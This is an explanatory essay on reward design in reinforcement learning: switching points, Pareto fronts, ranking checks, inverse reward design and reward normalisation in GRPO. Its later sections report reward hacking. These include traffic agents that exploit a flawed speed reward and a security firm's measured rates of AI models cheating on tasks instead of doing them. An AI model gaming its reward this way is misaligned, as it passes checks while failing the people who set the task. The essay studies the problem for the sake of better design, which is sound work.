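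This is decent evidence that the trained model is sensitive to details of its training, but it is a weak test of the theorem. To demonstrate a jump, Xu would have to make the change in the reward smaller and smaller and find that the change in behaviour does not shrink with it. Xu made only one change and does not give its size. Many small shifts in the answers can also add up to a large change in benchmark scores. It is also unclear how much of the difference is noise. Xu reports that two training frameworks gave comparable results, but describes one model per condition and says elsewhere that noise in training makes runs differ. The third run tests the theorem even less directly, because removing prompts may change the blending weights, which the theory holds fixed. Xu acknowledges that the framework lacks systematic empirical validation, which the box room doesn't need because its tie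 can be calculated.

A designer can also break a tie on purpose. Xu discusses work by Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a language model with a reward for correct answers, minus 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) above or below a requested length. A reward for correctness alone makes long and short solutions equally good, but with the penalty added, the model learned to keep to the requested length. Like per-step penalties, this one is easy to underestimate because it adds up. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

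### Smoothing the jump with chance

The jump happens because the agent always takes the best action, however narrow its lead. Entropy regularisation removes it by paying the agent to be unpredictable. Each step earns an extra $\alpha$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(Q(s,b)/\alpha\right)}$$

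where $Q$ now includes the payments for entropy. Two actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, so overtaking no longer matters much. Xu proved that if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the probability of any action changes by at most $\delta / \left(2\alpha(1-\gamma)\right)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the rewards can shift a probability by no more than 5 percentage points. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 50 points, which is continuous in the mathematical sense and not much comfort to the user.

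Suppose the robot makes a single random choice at the table between direct delivery and the full tour, with equal detours of 4 steps. With $\alpha = 1$, it takes the tour on 57% of trips at a step cost of 0.24 and on 43% at 0.26. The switch is now gradual, but near the old switching point the user can't predict whether a given report will take 6 steps or 34. Even at a step cost of 0.4, where direct delivery is clearly better, the robot takes the tour on about 1.5% of trips. A smaller $\alpha$ makes these tours rarer and the switch more abrupt. If the robot instead chose at random after every box, some trips would end by chance after two or three boxes.

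### Behaviours that no weights select

Suppose a designer scores three plans on promptness and information, with higher numbers better:

| Plan | Promptness | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Direct delivery | 10 | 0 |
| One short detour | 4 | 4 |
| Full tour | 0 | 10 |

No choice of weights makes the robot take the detour, even though neither of the other plans beats it on both scores and plenty of people would choose it. Let the weight on promptness be $w$ and the weight on information $1 - w$. Direct delivery then scores $10w$, the tour $10(1-w)$, and the detour 4 for every $w$. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so as a designer raises $w$, the robot switches straight from the tour to direct delivery at $w = 0.5$. If the detour scored 6 on both counts, it would win for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

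The layout of a room can cause this. Put the seven other boxes in an alcove that takes 14 steps to reach and return from, plus 2 steps for each box checked. The full tour again takes 28 extra steps and the switching point is again 0.25. A robot that looks into three boxes spends 20 extra steps, and at any step cost one of the extremes does better. Once it has paid for the drive, the other four boxes are cheap, and if they aren't worth 2 steps each then the drive was not worth making. (With equal detours of 4 steps and no alcove, a three-box trip is among the best plans only at exactly 0.25, where it ties with everything else.)

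Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps an agent's different scores separate, distinguish two sets of plans. The Pareto front contains every plan that no other plan beats on one score while at least matching it on the rest. The convex hull, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines it, contains only the plans that are best for some choice of weights. The detour is on the front but not in the hull, so no choice of weights makes it the best plan. This problem has been studied since at least 2008, when Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues published *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*. Weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

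*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a weighted sum works with any ordinary learning algorithm and can reach every point on the Pareto front when the front is convex, with no dents. Allowing random policies removes the dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that weights can then reach the whole front, but may miss part of it if random policies are not allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, for the problems it studies, the best compromise under any strictly increasing measure of preference mixes no more fixed plans than there are objectives, so at most two plans for two objectives.

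In the example, tossing a fair coin between direct delivery and the full tour gives an average of 5 on each score, which beats the detour. A designer who cares only about long-run averages should therefore prefer the coin. But each user still gets one of the extremes. Half wait for a full tour, and the other half get a robot that ignores everything except the requested box. The designer also has to specify the mixture separately from the weights, because at $w = 0.5$ both extremes and every mixture of them score the same. This is a switching point, so any small change in $w$ makes one of the extremes score highest.

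A robot can alternate between behaviours on a fixed schedule instead of choosing by coin toss. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example, adapted from White, with three actions that earn rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Alternating between the first two earns more on both objectives than always taking the third, whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. A robot could likewise tour the room on every second request, which would be predictable, but it would still never explore a moderate amount on any single request. Random choice is also unsuitable for some tasks. The survey mentions choosing a patient's treatment, and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that people often prefer policies without randomness for safety, accountability or ease of interpretation.

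Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran a test that closely resembles the robot's problem. A simulated submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take more steps to reach. Their version has ten undominated trade-offs, which form a non-convex front. They trained agents with 11 settings of the weights, from all the weight on one objective to all on the other. The 11 settings produced two behaviours, taking the nearest treasure and going for the most valuable one. An algorithm that uses no weights and instead keeps a set of undominated options found nine of the ten trade-offs.

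Non-linear scoring can select the moderate plan, as can a hard limit on delay. Al-Husaini and Rolf, in *Getting Priorities Right*, combined an agent's objectives with the formula

$$U = -\sum_k \exp\left(-(V_k - c_k)\right)$$

where $V_k$ is the expected return on objective $k$ and a larger $c_k$ gives that objective priority. A low score on any objective drags the total down sharply. With both priorities at zero, the detour in the table scores about −0.04 and each of the extremes about −1. Their simulated agents had to look after their energy and health while a curiosity reward drew them to rarely visited places. With the formula, agents explored well and kept themselves going, while agents with a plain weighted sum explored too much and took needless risks. Al-Husaini and Rolf set the scale of the curiosity reward by hand beforehand, so a weighted sum with less curiosity in it might have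 come out better. The formula also has a cost for the planner. Its total is no longer a sum of rewards step by step, so ordinary value iteration does not apply.

### Sweeping the weights

In a room this small, the practical method is to calculate the best policy at many settings and look at what it does. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so the designer can fix the bonus at 1 and vary the other two. An evenly spaced grid can still waste a lot of effort. In a second test, with three objectives, Shah and Jeewa trained at 64 settings and got no more than 14 distinct solutions.

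Each plan's return is a straight line in the step cost $c$, so the designer can search more quickly by calculating where the lines cross. The designer first finds the best plan at two distant step costs, say 0.1 and 1.1. In both rooms in the first table, these plans are the full tour, with return $17 - 34c$, and direct delivery, with return $10 - 6c$. The lines cross at 0.25, where both plans earn 8.5, so the designer next finds the best plan at that cost. With equal detours, the best return there is also 8.5, so no other plan can do better than both of these anywhere between the two starting costs. With unequal detours, the best return is 10, from a trip with three extra boxes. There is therefore at least one more behaviour, and the designer repeats the step with that trip and each of the first two plans. The search requires exact planning and a fixed environment. The designer has to start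 again if the discount factor or the rule for ending the episode changes, and the search can't detect jumps in behaviour that appear as a learner becomes more capable under unchanged weights.

For every setting, the record should include which boxes the robot checked, in what order, and how late it delivered, because very different behaviours can have similar scores. In the submarine test, Shah and Jeewa also measured hypervolume, a common summary of how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of solutions covers. The weighted sum reached 97% of the maximum hypervolume (777.66 out of 801.84) with only two of the ten behaviours. In the box room, raising the step penalty from 0.24 to 0.26 lowers the best return only from 8.84 to 8.44, so a graph of the return would barely show that the robot had stopped touring the room.

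The designer then has to choose a setting some distance from any switching point. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) shows that when the best action changes in an orderly way from state to state, the boundaries between actions are stable under small enough changes to the problem. Those boundaries separate states, not weights, but the same reasoning applies, since a small change can replace the best action only if another action's value is nearly as high. Xu's inequality gives a rough rule for how large the gap in value should be. If no reward is wrong by more than $\delta$, no action's value is wrong by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so a gap of more than twice that amount is safe. With $\delta = 0.001$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that means a gap of more than 0.2. The rule is based on the worst case at every step,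 so it will often be too cautious.

The lead is useful when the designer measures it against the best plan that onlookers would describe differently. With equal detours, the robot can make the full tour in 5,040 different orders that all earn the same return. An arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch it from one order to another, which is a jump in Xu's sense, but onlookers would still say that it looked in all the boxes. For a robot meant to tour the room, the designer can find one rival that onlookers would describe differently by removing the option of checking other boxes and recalculating the best return.

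Errors in the model of the room can matter as much as errors in the weights. At a step cost of 0.3, direct delivery beats the full tour by 1.4 if each detour takes 4 steps. If a detour really takes 3 steps, the switching point rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the robot tours the room. At a step cost of 0.4, it would still go straight to the requested box unless a detour took fewer than 2.5 steps.

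## Checking a reward before training

Calculating the best plan at many settings of the weights shows a designer what the robot will do, but somebody still has to judge whether the user wants that. The calculation also requires a complete model of the room and a planner that can search it. A designer who has neither can still catch many bad rewards by writing out a few plans, asking the user's opinion of them and doing some arithmetic.

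### Ranking four plans

This example uses the same room, with detours of 1 to 7 steps, a reward of 10 for the report, 1 for each extra box and no discounting. The designer writes down four plans and asks the user to rank them before working out any returns, so that the numbers can't influence the ranking. This user doesn't mind a short delay if the robot learns something on the way.

| User's rank | Plan | Steps | Return at step cost 0.1 | Return at step cost 0.4 |
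|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two nearest extra boxes, then report | 9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | Direct delivery | 6 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| 3 | All boxes, then report | 34 | 13.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | All boxes, no report | 32 | 3.8 | −5.8 |

(The returns leave out the bonus for the requested box, which all four plans collect.)

At a step cost of 0.1, the full tour has the highest return although the user ranked it third, so the designer can reject these weights without training the robot. At 0.4, ranking the plans by return gives the user's order. The list includes the last plan, which nobody would ask for, because a reward that ranks it near the top has a serious fault.

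*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checks published reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone prefers the parked car. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return. A reward for distance covered produces this result whenever half the journey earns more than the penalty for the collision.

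They also checked how much risk each reward tolerates, by adding a third drive that arrives safely. At some probability of success $p$, setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Knox and colleagues converted each reward's $p$ into kilometres driven per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. A designer might argue that a heavy collision penalty teaches a beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

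The same calculation works for the curious robot if the user might leave before it returns. At a step penalty of 0.1, direct delivery earns 9.4, while the full tour earns 13.6 if the user is still there and 3.6 if not. Solving $9.4 = 13.6p + 3.6(1-p)$ gives $p = 0.58$, so the tour has the higher expected reward as long as the chance that the user leaves is below 42%. At a step penalty of 0.4, the two-box trip is worth taking only if that chance is below 8%. Users can say whether they would accept these odds without knowing what a reward function is.

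One of the eight checks listed by Knox and colleagues is whether any term rewards behaviour the designer believes will lead to good outcomes, when it could reward the outcomes themselves. They found such terms in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. For example, one reward penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The curiosity bonus rewards an outcome if the user wants to know what is in the other boxes, and the designer can then weigh that outcome against delay. If the bonus is only there to help the robot learn, it rewards a means, which the robot may pursue even when that is worse for the user.

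The designer can also check that the full specification is written down. Of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only 1 thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, rule for ending an episode and length of time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the papers' authors. Without those details, even the ranking check can fail. Suppose the user adds a fifth plan, staying at the table. With a step penalty of 0.4, this plan earns 0 if the episode ends at once and −40 if the penalty runs for 100 steps. The tour with no report earns −4.8, including the bonus for the requested box. That is worse than staying at the table if the episode ends at once, but far better if it runs for 100 steps.

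Knox and colleagues also asked the authors how they had chosen their rewards. All eight groups that answered had used trial and error. They trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the weights and trained again. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning.

### A score for the ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the ranking check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a course of action. The coefficient compares the trajectories in pairs, using Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

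$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Four plans make six pairs. At a step cost of 0.1, the full tour scores higher than both the two-box trip and direct delivery, but the user ranks it below them, so $P = 4$, $Q = 2$ and the coefficient is 0.33. At 0.25, the full tour ties with direct delivery and the other five pairs match the user's ranking, so the coefficient is $5/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.91. At 0.4, all six pairs match and the coefficient is 1.

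Reward weights with a perfect score can still produce different behaviours. Every step cost between 0.25 and 0.67 scores 1 on these four plans, but within that range the best trip includes three extra boxes at step costs below 0.33, two between 0.33 and 0.5, and one above 0.5. The coefficient is the same for all of them because the user never ranked a trip with one or three extra boxes. If the user also ranks those trips, and puts both below the two-box trip, only step costs between 0.33 and 0.5 still score 1.

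The coefficient also counts every pair equally, however serious the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues give a driving example in which arriving safely earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. A policy that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked despite the crashes. This is the only one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so the coefficient is still fairly high, at 0.67.

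Changes to the reward that preserve the ranking also preserve the coefficient. One such change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential-based shaping, which adds hints to the reward that, over an endless run, change the return of every trajectory from the same starting point by the same amount. A curiosity bonus isn't potential-based shaping, because a robot that checks more boxes gets more reward.

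Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners a ranking of 12 trajectories and asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions. When the practitioners saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. Their rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

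These effects are large, but the setting was easy. Participants chose between finished rewards for a small grid world instead of writing their own, and three of the 11 made no mistakes even without the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own scoring rule. A real user would have to spend time watching the trajectories and deciding which are better, and the study did not count that time.

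Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed some of this in the follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Everyone saw the returns of 15 pairs of landings that one of the researchers had judged, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient after each change. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.042$ on a one-sided test), and the groups are tiny. One complete success and four complete failures would produce both the 20% and the reported standard error. Tuning was still hard work, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

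Muslimani and colleagues therefore let a computer do the tuning. The coefficient jumps whenever two trajectories swap places, which makes it hard to optimise by small steps, so they replaced each comparison with a smooth curve:

$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\right]$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and a larger $\alpha$ brings the curve closer to the original jump. With weights the method learned from 148 human judgements, the lander reached the pad in 70% of attempts. With weights from the usual method of learning from preferences, it reached the pad in 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the simulator's built-in reward, it reached the pad in every attempt.

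In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the weights learned from preferences matched the driving style those preferences described, and the trained agents drove in that style. Preferences for aggressive driving produced a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions, while preferences for timid driving produced no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. For the box-checking robot, though, learning from the user's four ranked plans would still not determine the step cost, because every value between 0.25 and 0.67 ranks the plans correctly.

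Designers can also use rankings only to filter rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write rewards. One of these methods, CARD, checks whether a new reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones.

### How well people do unaided

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design a reward for a version of Singh and colleagues' task, in which an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The participants chose a learning algorithm and set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Any of the algorithms on offer could have learned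 from a reward that matched the score, 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry, but 97% of the participants added further rewards or penalties.

Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to calculate the best policy under each submitted reward. This policy was right for 83% of the participants when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but it was right in every layout for only 47%, so the other 53% had written a reward that did not correctly specify the task they were given.

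The main cause was that people judged each situation separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink, which earns 0.3 a step, or nearly 60 over an episode. The walk to the food can take nine steps, and the agent has only about a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of getting there without becoming thirsty. Adding up the rewards for "stay and drink" and for "go back and forth" would have exposed the fault, but only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The inequalities of Walker and colleagues could lead to the same mistake, because they compare the sizes of single rewards rather than the totals over a trip.

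Trial and error also led people to discard good rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed during training, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, so a reward's rank at one discount factor was almost useless for predicting its rank at the other.

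These results come from a one-hour session on one toy problem, a sixteen-square grid. The bar for counting as an "expert" was also low, since passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough. Still, professional designers usually face harder problems than this one.

Somebody reviewing a finished reward has to predict what the robot will do with it. A practitioner quoted by Muslimani and colleagues found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that people can understand every weight and still be unable to work out the plan that follows. They therefore suggest testing both kinds of understanding. To show that they understand the reward, people describe what matters to the robot and pick out its features and weights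 from a list. They then choose the best of several trajectories and demonstrate the one they think is best, which tests whether they can work out the plan.

Sanneman and Shah propose scoring a demonstration by its return as a share of the best possible return. This score is far too lenient near a switching point. In the room where each detour takes 4 steps, with a step cost of 0.24, a reviewer who predicts direct delivery scores 8.56 out of 8.84, or 97%, although the robot will look into every box. It is better to score the reviewer's list of the boxes they expect the robot to look into.

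Splitting the return by type of reward may also help. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two aids on 124 people watching an agent play a strategy game. One showed where the agent was directing its attention, and the other showed bars for each type of reward it expected. Only people who had both aids understood the agent significantly better than people who had neither. In the box room, at a step cost of 0.1, the full tour's return of 13.6 consists of 10 for the report, 7 for the boxes and −3.4 for the time, which shows that the step cost is too low.

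### Treating the reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes this often, a robot might do better not to take its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

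Here $\tilde w$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the weights that would express what they want, and $\tilde M$ for the setting they had in mind. $\xi$ is the course of action that the written weights produce in that setting, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its totals, such as boxes checked and steps taken. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. In words, designers tend to write weights that lead to behaviour they like in the setting they have in mind. The robot infers the designer's likely intentions from the written weights.

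For example, a designer might write a step cost of 0.4 for the room with unequal detours, where it produces the two-box trip. A step cost of 0.45 would have produced the same trip, so the robot has no reason to favour one value over the other as what the designer meant. The robot then moves to a room with three extra boxes in an alcove. Reaching the alcove and returning takes 4 steps, plus 1 step per box. Visiting all three boxes adds 0.2 to the return at a step cost of 0.4, but subtracts 0.15 at 0.45. A robot that takes the 0.4 literally goes into the alcove. A robot that uses inverse reward design treats both values as possible, and if it plans for the worst of the likely weights, it stays out.

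Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid of grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer's reward covered only these three kinds of ground, but the test maps also contained lava. Robots that followed the reward as written often drove into the lava. Robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning mostly avoided it, even when they had no sensor reading that meant "lava". Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted each square into one of the known types. The robots following the reward as written could then mistake lava for the target, and inverse reward design became harder because it had to infer from behaviour planned on the sorted map. No human designers took part, so the tests don't show whether real designers' mistakes follow the formula. Booth and colleagues' results do support the premise, since many of their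 participants wrote rewards that were valid in some layouts and wrong in others.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids everything its designer did not foresee, including good things, such as a giant pot of gold. This caution would make a robot meant to investigate unfamiliar things much less useful. The researchers expected the solution to involve asking the designer follow-up questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a robot arm names the feature its reward leaves unclear before asking for a demonstration. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that collects more evidence at the start. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, so they don't have to find one set of weights that works everywhere, and the method infers a common intention from all the rewards.

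### When the designer has the wrong room in mind

Inverse reward design looks for a single true reward that holds both in the setting the designer imagined and in the real one. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) proved that there may be no such reward. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. Every reward that the supervisor would approve makes the robot press the wrong switch. However, the example depends on rewarding the presses. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever switch leads there, which illustrates why Knox and colleagues want rewards to measure outcomes.

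Rewarding outcomes doesn't remove the problem if the designer misjudges how many steps a detour takes. With a penalty of 0.3 per step, the robot goes straight to the requested box if each detour takes 4 steps, but tours the room if each takes 3. If the designer believes the number is 4 and it is really 3, the ranking check would not catch the mistake, because the designer would calculate the returns from the same wrong distances. Timing one real detour would show that it takes 3 steps.

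Mechergui and Sreedharan define a reward as misspecified if at least one policy that is best in the real environment breaks one of the person's expectations, such as reaching a certain state or staying out of another. Their method takes the written reward and the person's mistaken picture of the environment, and works out which states every best policy would visit in that picture and which states none would. It then looks for a plan in the real environment that visits every state in the first group and none in the second. If it can't find one, it asks the person about the states that conflict. In the room with the misjudged detours, the robot would leave the other seven boxes alone, because no best plan in the designer's picture touches them.

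On five kinds of grid world, the method used between 1 and 14 questions on average and never violated an expectation. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which can't use questions, violated between 1 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since a program answered its questions without error. The method also needs a complete description of what the person believes about the environment, and a designer who could supply that could probably correct the mistaken belief instead.

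### Plans that nobody wrote down

All of these checks cover only the possibilities that somebody thought of. A ranking covers the plans on the list, and inverse reward design considers only the features and candidate rewards that its designers gave it. Suppose the robot's software marks a box as unknown again whenever the box moves. The robot can then nudge a box with its base and look inside again. At a step cost of 0.4, these two steps earn a bonus of 1 for a total step cost of 0.8, a net gain of 0.2. Without discounting or a time limit, another round always increases the total reward, so the robot never reports. The user's four plans still score a perfect 1. Value iteration would find this loop, but only if the model of the room allows boxes to move.

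Knox and colleagues describe the same fault in agents that drive in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly. Once somebody has seen such behaviour, the designer can easily check the reward by comparing the return of that trajectory with the return of the same trajectory without the bad part. Until then, the designer does not know which trajectory to check.

A more varied list of trajectories helps. Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards, so this check requires some training. They found that 12 trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200, which is encouraging because users can't rank 1,200. But a trick that none of those agents discovered would be missing from both sets.

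Designers can also test a reward in different environments and let a computer choose them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments from which the designer will learn most about the current reward's faults. With simulated designers, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the ones that looked hardest. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Likewise, a designer who tests a curious robot's reward only in crowded storerooms could miss a fault that appears in a room with two boxes.

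## Comparing the trained agent with the calculation

A robot that learns by trial and error follows whatever policy its training produces. That policy may earn less reward than the one value iteration calculates, or more if the real room allows something missing from the model.

The trained agent and the calculation are most likely to disagree near a switching point. With detours of 4 steps and a step cost of 0.24, each extra box adds only 0.04 to the return. If people get in the robot's way, so that trip length has a standard deviation of one step, the return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 0.24. To compare trips that differ by one box, the robot would need about 290 of each kind before the average difference was two standard errors above zero. At a step cost of 0.1, an extra box adds 0.6 and the standard deviation of the return is only 0.1, so one trip of each kind is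 enough.

### Learners of different ability

A learner can also miss the best plan because it isn't capable enough, and a larger version trained on the same reward may then behave differently. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on a second, "true" reward that expressed what the designer wanted. Within each simulation, the largest neural network had at least a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

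In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The agent controls some of the joining cars, and the other cars follow a model of human driving. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the cars behind them a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. The cars already on the motorway then didn't have to brake, and because they far outnumber the joining cars, the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

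Stopping earns more of the written reward than merging, so an exact calculation would probably have predicted stopping from the start. A designer who tested only a small network would have approved the reward. Similarly, a box-checking robot with a small network might deliver directly at a step cost of 0.1 because it has not learned to make seven detours in a row, and the designer could mistake this for an effect of the reward weights.

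Pan and colleagues sorted their nine rewards by the kind of flaw:

| Flaw in the reward | Rewards | True reward fell | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure in place of the intended one | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, but over too small an area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the four rewards that had only their weights wrong, one failed, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who has the right terms but is unsure of their weights. But four is a small sample, and the result depends on how far off Pan and colleagues set the weights. The table also understates the problem, because it lists *Riverraid* with too small a penalty for jerky movement as a success. In a separate test of that reward, training the agent for longer improved the true reward at first and then lowered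 it.

In most of the simulations, the written reward and the true reward were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the flaw. So a designer who sees both rewards rise early in training can't conclude that they will keep rising together.

Those experiments used networks that are small by today's standards, and the evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that its more capable models had become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards. In late 2026 the security company Gray Swan tested how often AI models cheat on a task instead of doing it. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve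 Higher Scores* gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a weaker model than either. So more capable models don't necessarily exploit flaws more. This fits the earlier results, because Pan and colleagues kept each reward fixed while the network grew, whereas a company can change the training along with the model.

### Weights that the training code changes

Training code often alters rewards before the agent learns from them. Some code clips them, replacing any reward outside a set range with the nearest end of the range. If the range is −1 to 1, a task reward of 10 becomes 1. At a step cost of 0.1, direct delivery is then worth 0.4 instead of 9.4, and the full tour is worth 3.6 even if the user leaves before the robot returns. Clipping therefore makes the tour the better choice even if the user is certain to leave, whereas under the written reward it was better only if the chance of the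 user leaving was below 42%.

Normalisation has less obvious effects. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same prompt several times. The code adds up the rewards for each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this discards information. For example, if one of two answers earns neither of two yes-or-no rewards, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both.

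Liu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward separately and only then add them up:

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the answer's score on reward $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's average and standard deviation for that reward, and $w_k$ is the weight. An answer that satisfies both rewards now gets an advantage of 1.41 over one that satisfies neither. But Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, if the averages and standard deviations stay constant, the learner in effect weights each reward by $w_k/\sigma_k$ rather than $w_k$.

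Suppose the box-checking robot learns this way, with detours of 4 steps and a step cost of 0.4. It tries two trips and compares them:

| | Direct delivery | Full tour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra boxes | 0 | 7 |
| Steps | 6 | 34 |
| Return under the written reward | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Boxes, normalised | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Time saved, normalised | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Advantage (boxes + 0.4 × time saved) | −0.42 | 0.42 |

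The written reward favours direct delivery by 4.2, but training pushes the robot towards the full tour. The number of steps varies four times as much as the number of boxes, so dividing each by its standard deviation makes the step cost four times smaller relative to the bonus. A written step cost of 0.4 acts like 0.1, and the switching point moves from 0.25 to 1. The task reward cancels out, as before. If the designer had multiplied the time by 0.4 before normalising, the division would also have cancelled the 0.4, and the two trips would have tied at any step cost.

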